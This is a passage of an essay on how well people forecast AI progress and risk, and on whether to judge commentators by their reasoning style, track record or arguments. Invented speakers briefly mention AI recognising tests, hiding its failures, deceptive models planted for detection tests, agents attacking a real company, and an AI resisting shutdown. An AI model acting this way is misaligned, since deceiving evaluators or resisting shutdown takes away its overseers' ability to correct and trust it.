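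Mathematics surprised forecasters most. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for *Wave 2* (2025) whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave probabilities of about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

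An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such miss isn't strong evidence of poor forecasting. It also can't show which of the three groups forecasts better, because they gave roughly the same answer. But most of the misses on AI's abilities since 2022 have been in the same direction. This resembles the earlier example of the good decade, in which the optimist beat the fox because the trend was so strong. People who expected rapid improvement have been more accurate about its pace so far, although the forecasters in the 2025 survey who gave the earliest dates did no better than the others. These results don't show who is right about danger.

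One widely noticed figure from the panel was 23% for a scenario of rapid progress. According to a correction discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this was the share of panellists whom respondents expected to choose that scenario, not the probability they gave it. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* mentions a plan to find out what the most accurate forecasters believe about other topics, which would allow another test of the tournament's near-zero correlations.

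### No measure of thinking style

None of these studies measured thinking style. They compared people by profession, record in earlier tournaments, AI timelines or fears about AI, and none included a fox–hedgehog or open-mindedness questionnaire. Comparing superforecasters with experts is a poor substitute, because the Good Judgment Project picked most superforecasters for their accuracy, not for how they reasoned.

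The two sides in the adversarial collaboration may think differently. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the sceptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered emails more, and may therefore be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. The researchers suggest future work on both ideas, and on whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast less accurately.

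Trust in long arguments might reflect a thinking style, but commenters on the summary disagreed about what it shows. One argued that people concerned about AI need such arguments because they are predicting a break with all of history, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing like it has ever happened. If so, the difference comes from the question and would disappear on other topics. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them and why. Both may be right. To tell whether this trust is a thinking style, researchers would have to check whether the same people also trust long arguments on subjects where they have no strong view.

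A better study could use explanations that forecasters have already written. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that participants wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the panel's first three surveys. Researchers could use Karvetski and colleagues' software to score these explanations for balance and for the use of comparison classes. As the questions close, they could check whether style, timelines or fear of catastrophe best predicts accuracy.

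## How far reasoning style can be used to judge views on AI

Without AI forecasting studies that measured thinking style, anyone who wants to judge AI commentators by how they reason has to borrow the evidence from political forecasting, with an argument like this:

1. How people reason predicts how accurate their forecasts are.
2. What they believe does not.
3. Both findings also hold for forecasts about AI.
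4. Readers can tell how commentators reason from what they publish.
5. Readers should therefore give more weight to AI commentators who reason well, whatever those commentators conclude.

Reasoning style predicts accuracy only weakly. The correlations are about 0.10 for questionnaires, 0.20 for software that scored paid forecasters' written reasons, and 0.30 in Tetlock's study.

The claim that beliefs don't matter is less well supported. Tetlock's study could rule out a large gap in accuracy between left and right but not a small one, and people who expected fast AI progress have so far been more accurate about its pace. The argument depends on this claim only for the words "whatever those commentators conclude". If beliefs also mattered, style would still be useful, but a reader who looked only at style would miss relevant information.

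Nobody knows whether the findings carry over to AI, and there is reason to doubt that they do for views on long-run danger. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about 2100 than the others. If good forecasters are equally common at every level of worry, counting only their estimates would not change the average estimate of the danger. After the next batch of questions closes in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk.

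Readers are also probably worse than software at judging style. The paid forecasters wrote an average of 57 explanations each, on questions somebody else had chosen, while someone reading about AI usually sees an edited essay or interview on a subject the commentator picked. If a reader's impression of style has a correlation of 0.5 with the software's score and is otherwise unrelated to accuracy, its correlation with accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Readers also have their own opinions about AI, and most of us find it easier to see fairness in people who agree with us.

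### Turning correlations into odds

A correlation between style and accuracy can be converted into the chance that, of two people chosen at random, the one with the better style score is also the more accurate. If both traits are roughly normally distributed, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, credits the formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons, which have a correlation of 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

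Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) split the chance that two people rank in the same order on both traits into two equal parts: the first person is ahead on both, or behind on both. With no correlation, each part has a probability of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. A positive correlation r adds arcsin(r)/(2π) to each part. This is 0.016 for r = 0.10, which makes the total 53%, and 0.048 for r = 0.30, which makes it 60%.

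Two people chosen at random often have similar style scores, so style does little to separate them. The table also shows the chance when their scores are two standard deviations apart, and the result when a reader ranks ten people and follows the top one.

| Basis for choosing | Correlation with accuracy | Random pair | Pair far apart | Average standing of the top one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
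| Style questionnaire | 0.10 | 53% | 56% | 56th percentile |
| Software's score for written reasons | 0.20 | 56% | 61% | 62nd percentile |
| Fox score in Tetlock's study | 0.30 | 60% | 67% | 68th percentile |
| Scored record from an earlier season | 0.45 | 65% | 76% | 76th percentile |
| Scored record from the same period | 0.74 | 77% | 94% | 87th percentile |

The odds of 56% and 67% given earlier for two equal camps match the fourth column, because such camps are in effect two standard deviations apart.

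A 53% chance should change a reader's mind only a little. If a careful commentator puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and a careless one puts it at 2%, their plain average is 11%. Weighting them 53 to 47 gives 11.5%, and weighting them 60 to 40 gives 12.8%. A scored record good enough to justify weights of 77 to 23 would give 15.9%. Using the odds as weights is crude, but on any sensible method the adjustment for style is small compared with the disagreement.

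### Records that people have and records they borrow

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also found that past accuracy was the best predictor of future accuracy, but hardly any AI commentators have a scored forecasting record.

Robin Hanson thinks pundits' predictions are rarely tracked mostly because there is little demand for it. In the Cato Unbound debate, he says a well-connected reporter told him that a big media firm in the Washington area had dropped a large project to record pundits' predictions, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson would like to see public bets instead, because the two sides have to define their disagreement precisely and the payment shows who was right. He also wants it to be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet.

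*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, could be the start of such a record. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each estimated the probability that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome more than 2.5 times the probability Erdil did, and if it doesn't, Erdil will have given the outcome more than 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did. Neither result would settle who forecasts better, so it helps that they also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI by the end of 2027 that can beat any game on the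 Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

People with no forecasting record on AI are sometimes judged by their record in another field. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself, and the blog's introduction recommends him as someone who predicted the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them. This counts in his favour, especially since he was right to expect fast progress, which can't come from a habit of doubting new technology. But skill in one field may not transfer to another. In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

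In *Where I stand on RSI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Lambert (2026) criticizes a whole community for its poor forecasting record. He recalls the loud debates of 2023 and 2024 about AI safety and openly released models, and says the main risks "did not arrive in the forecasted timelines". This would be stronger evidence if we knew who forecast what, and with what probability. The loudest people may have given early dates while most others gave late ones or none.

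### Objections to judging by style

Careful-sounding prose is easy to imitate. Anyone can ask a language model to add a few "howevers" and a fair summary of the other side to a dogmatist's essay. Honest writers can also give a misleading impression of how they reason, since forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were poor judges of whether they had really used comparison classes. The best protection is to look for evidence that takes time to produce, such as five years of dated forecasts.

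Open-minded people can also reach extreme conclusions. In Tetlock's study, foxes with extreme politics were about as accurate as moderate ones. With AI, it isn't obvious which views are extreme. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median was 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, or odds of more than 800 to 1 against. The sceptics' forecast is the more confident one, even though 20% may sound more extreme. That confidence may be justified, because most unprecedented events deserve low odds, but a reader who marks people down for being sure of themselves should apply that test to both groups.

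I find the objection from the choice of questions harder to answer.

Caution improved accuracy in Tetlock's study, where most questions ended in "no change", but it may not do so for AI. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Someone who expects next year's models to handle tasks about as long as this year's will sound prudent but be wrong by a factor of ten. Foxes can also start from the trend, though, and those who revise readily will switch to it when the data support it. So it is safer to judge people by how they revise their forecasts than by how little change they expect.

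The direction of a forecaster's error matters as well as its size when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose an AI disaster has a true chance of 10% and would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution that prevents it costs 5. One forecaster says 2% and another says 18%. Both are 8 points off, so their expected Brier scores are identical. A government that believes the first forecaster will skip the precaution, because 2% of 100 is less than 5, and its expected loss will be 10. A government that believes the second will take the precaution and lose 5.

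John Cochrane says in the Cato debate that we should insure against events according to how painful they would be as well as how probable. But forecasters should leave the pain out of their probability estimates, so that it is weighed only when deciding what to do. If forecasters who think the risk is 2% say 18% to be safe, a government can't compare AI with other dangers or tell when a precaution costs more than it is worth.

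### Weighing people or weighing arguments

A person's reasoning style and track record help show how far to trust them, but they don't show whether a particular argument is sound. Dogmatic and open-minded people can both make good and bad arguments. Someone who can check every step of an argument gains almost nothing from knowing who made it. Most people can't check arguments about AI this way, and they disagree about what to do instead.

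The best-known exchange on this began when the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone else to develop and popularise the fear that AI will kill everybody, had begun to describe this outcome as virtually certain. Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than the estimate of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

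Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power, and their AI then transforming the world very quickly. Garfinkel thought that progress since then counted against this scenario because it had needed huge amounts of computing power and data. He also gave Yudkowsky less credit because he had not seen him publicly take these misses into account.

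Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and gave about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. He later said that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it. The main weakness of a list chosen this way, compared with a scored record, is that it omits the total number of predictions, so readers can't tell whether three bad ones came out of five or fifty. Hanson also had a miss in the 2008 debate, when he praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel considers a dead end.

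Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, while people who never make big claims have no embarrassing predictions. He added that people who adjust their published views towards everyone else's will look better calibrated than those who publish their own unadjusted views. But readers who defer only to the better-calibrated group are deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He would correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight, because he thinks the main use of deference is to learn which ideas to take seriously.

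Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this suits researchers better than people who have to make decisions. He guessed that Yudkowsky's probability of doom was about 99.99%. Someone who believes that should value work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases at only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without AI risk, because the work matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who puts doom below 50% would cut its value by less than half.

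Ngo answered with a different calculation. It assumes that the value of funding an organisation depends on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are right, and that Yudkowsky puts the probability of this at 90% while everyone else puts it at 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and giving it 30% of the weight produces 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about twice the 10% a funder would use after ignoring Yudkowsky, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision when so much else is uncertain.

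Shah's and Ngo's examples come out differently almost entirely because Ngo first corrects the 99.99%. Halving that figure raises the chance of surviving AI from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2. So a reader who defers to somebody's worldview still has to judge how overconfident that person is, and a track record is the natural evidence to use. Ngo seems right about whose ideas to read, but Shah seems right about which probabilities to act on.

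Some people would judge views on AI without considering the track records of those who hold them. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him, has explained his views at length so that others can judge them on their merits, and has often warned against too much deference. But Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to decide whether some use of nanotechnology was feasible, he wouldn't want to spend them learning chemistry and ignore people who had already studied the question. Readers can also miss gaps in an argument that persuades them. Garfinkel thinks this happened with the early arguments for AI risk, which often assumed a very sudden leap in AI ability without showing that one was likely.

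That example has become less one-sided since 2022. Several forecasters now expect AI to speed up its own development dramatically, though with enormous computing power and not in a basement. Because later events can make a forecaster's record look better or worse, judgments of that record should be dated, as forecasts are.

### Four invented statements

The following statements are all about AI killing more than a tenth of the people alive by 2100. Two of the speakers are worried and two are not.

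Leila says, "I put it at 30%. If developers can show by 2030 that they reliably catch deceptive models that outside testers have planted, I'll lower it to 15%. The best argument against me is that people usually notice when a dangerous technology fails on a small scale, and fix it. I think AI may be an exception because it could hide its failures. I said 15% in 2023 and raised it when models began to recognise tests."

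Graham says: "Sadly, it is hard to see how this could end well. Perhaps the people who disagree haven't thought about it, or perhaps their salaries depend on not doing so. When a new model behaves nicely, that may only mean it has learnt to hide. I have been saying this for ten years."

Rosa says: "The doom talk is wrong and I'll bet against it. I put the chance at 1%, up from 0.5% before this summer, when agents in a security test attacked a real company. I'll raise it to 10% if, by 2030, an AI keeps itself running for a month while its developer tries to shut it down. The worriers are right that nobody can reliably check what a model is aiming at."

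Dennis says, "Every new technology has frightened people, and they have been wrong every time. The worriers are selling books. When a model misbehaves, engineers have found a bug, and they will fix it as they always do."

| Speaker | Stated probability | Evidence that would change the view | Treatment of rivals | Recorded revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila (worried, open-minded) | 30% | Tests that catch planted deceptive models | Gives their best argument and answers it | 15% to 30%, with a reason |
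| Graham (worried, dogmatic) | None | None, since good behaviour counts as hiding | Questions their motives | None in ten years |
| Rosa (not worried, open-minded) | 1% | An AI that resists shutdown for a month | Accepts one of their points | 0.5% to 1%, with a reason |
| Dennis (not worried, dogmatic) | None | None, since failures count as ordinary bugs | Questions their motives | None |

Rosa has told everyone what would prove her wrong, and Graham hasn't. A reader who went by tone would have been misled, because Graham says "perhaps" twice and sounds regretful, while Rosa is blunt.

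Statements that name evidence can also be checked for consistency. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If Leila thinks there is a 40% chance that the tests will work, she has to go up to 40% if they don't, because 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 40% = 30%. If she says she would stay at 30%, her probabilities are inconsistent. Rosa's probabilities of 1% now and 10% after an AI resists shutdown imply that she thinks there is at most a 10% chance of that happening by 2030. She didn't state this forecast, but it can be scored in a few years. Graham fails the check because he treats good behaviour as a bad sign and presumably treats bad behaviour as one too.

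The evidence for the four checks is uneven. In the Good Judgment Project, frequent revision, revision in small steps, and weighing opposing views in writing all predicted accuracy. A stated probability is useful mainly because other people can score it. Naming in advance what would change one's mind is closer to a proposal. In the Cato debate, Gardner and Tetlock imagine both sides of a policy dispute specifying the outcomes they expect and the conditions under which they would say "I was wrong".

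A reader who has set aside Graham and Dennis still has to choose between 30% and 1%, and style can't help because Leila and Rosa both pass. Even the method of averaging now matters more than style. The plain average of their estimates is 15.5%, but averaging the odds geometrically, as some researchers recommend, gives about 6%. To get any further, the reader has to look at whether AI really could hide its failures. Graham or Dennis may still turn out to be right, and the reader should still consider Graham's version of that argument.

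### A public change of mind

Patel's revision of his views on AI is a useful real example because he had put his earlier views in writing. In June 2025, Patel (2025) said he would take an even bet on 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and on 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. His main reason was that models didn't improve with experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, and could not teach them his preferences as he could teach an editor. He quoted two Anthropic researchers who expected reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026, and explained why he would bet against them. In December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was still fairly pessimistic about the short term and very optimistic about the long term.

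In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) writes that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributes the change to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. He also cites mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

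Patel also quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where a method that works is valuable even if nobody learns anything deep from it. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answered critics individually. One had asked whether he used AI in a real job. He conceded that current models are worse than humans at almost everything and still can't edit his videos, but argued that narrow progress in AI research would lead to general progress.

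Patel gives his old view, his new view, the reasons for the change and the objections to it, so readers can check each of them. This doesn't show that the new view is correct, and the new view is harder to score than the old one because "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year" gives no probability and the milestones differ from those he chose in 2025.

Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but should have made many of these updates months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. The complaint about lateness follows from the rule Leila had to obey, that a current estimate should equal the average of the estimates one might hold later, weighted by their probability. Suppose someone puts superintelligence by 2030 at 20%, but thinks there is a 70% chance of seeing a report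 that will move them to 50%, and otherwise expects to drop to 10%. Their estimate should already be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

Some of the evidence Patel cites was available sooner. Anthropic reported in September that Claude had led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Patel says his views changed over three months, so the November essay may describe the end of a gradual shift. It takes a series of revisions to show whether somebody is usually prompt or usually late, and the series is more informative if it includes moves in both directions, like those of the AI Futures Project researchers.
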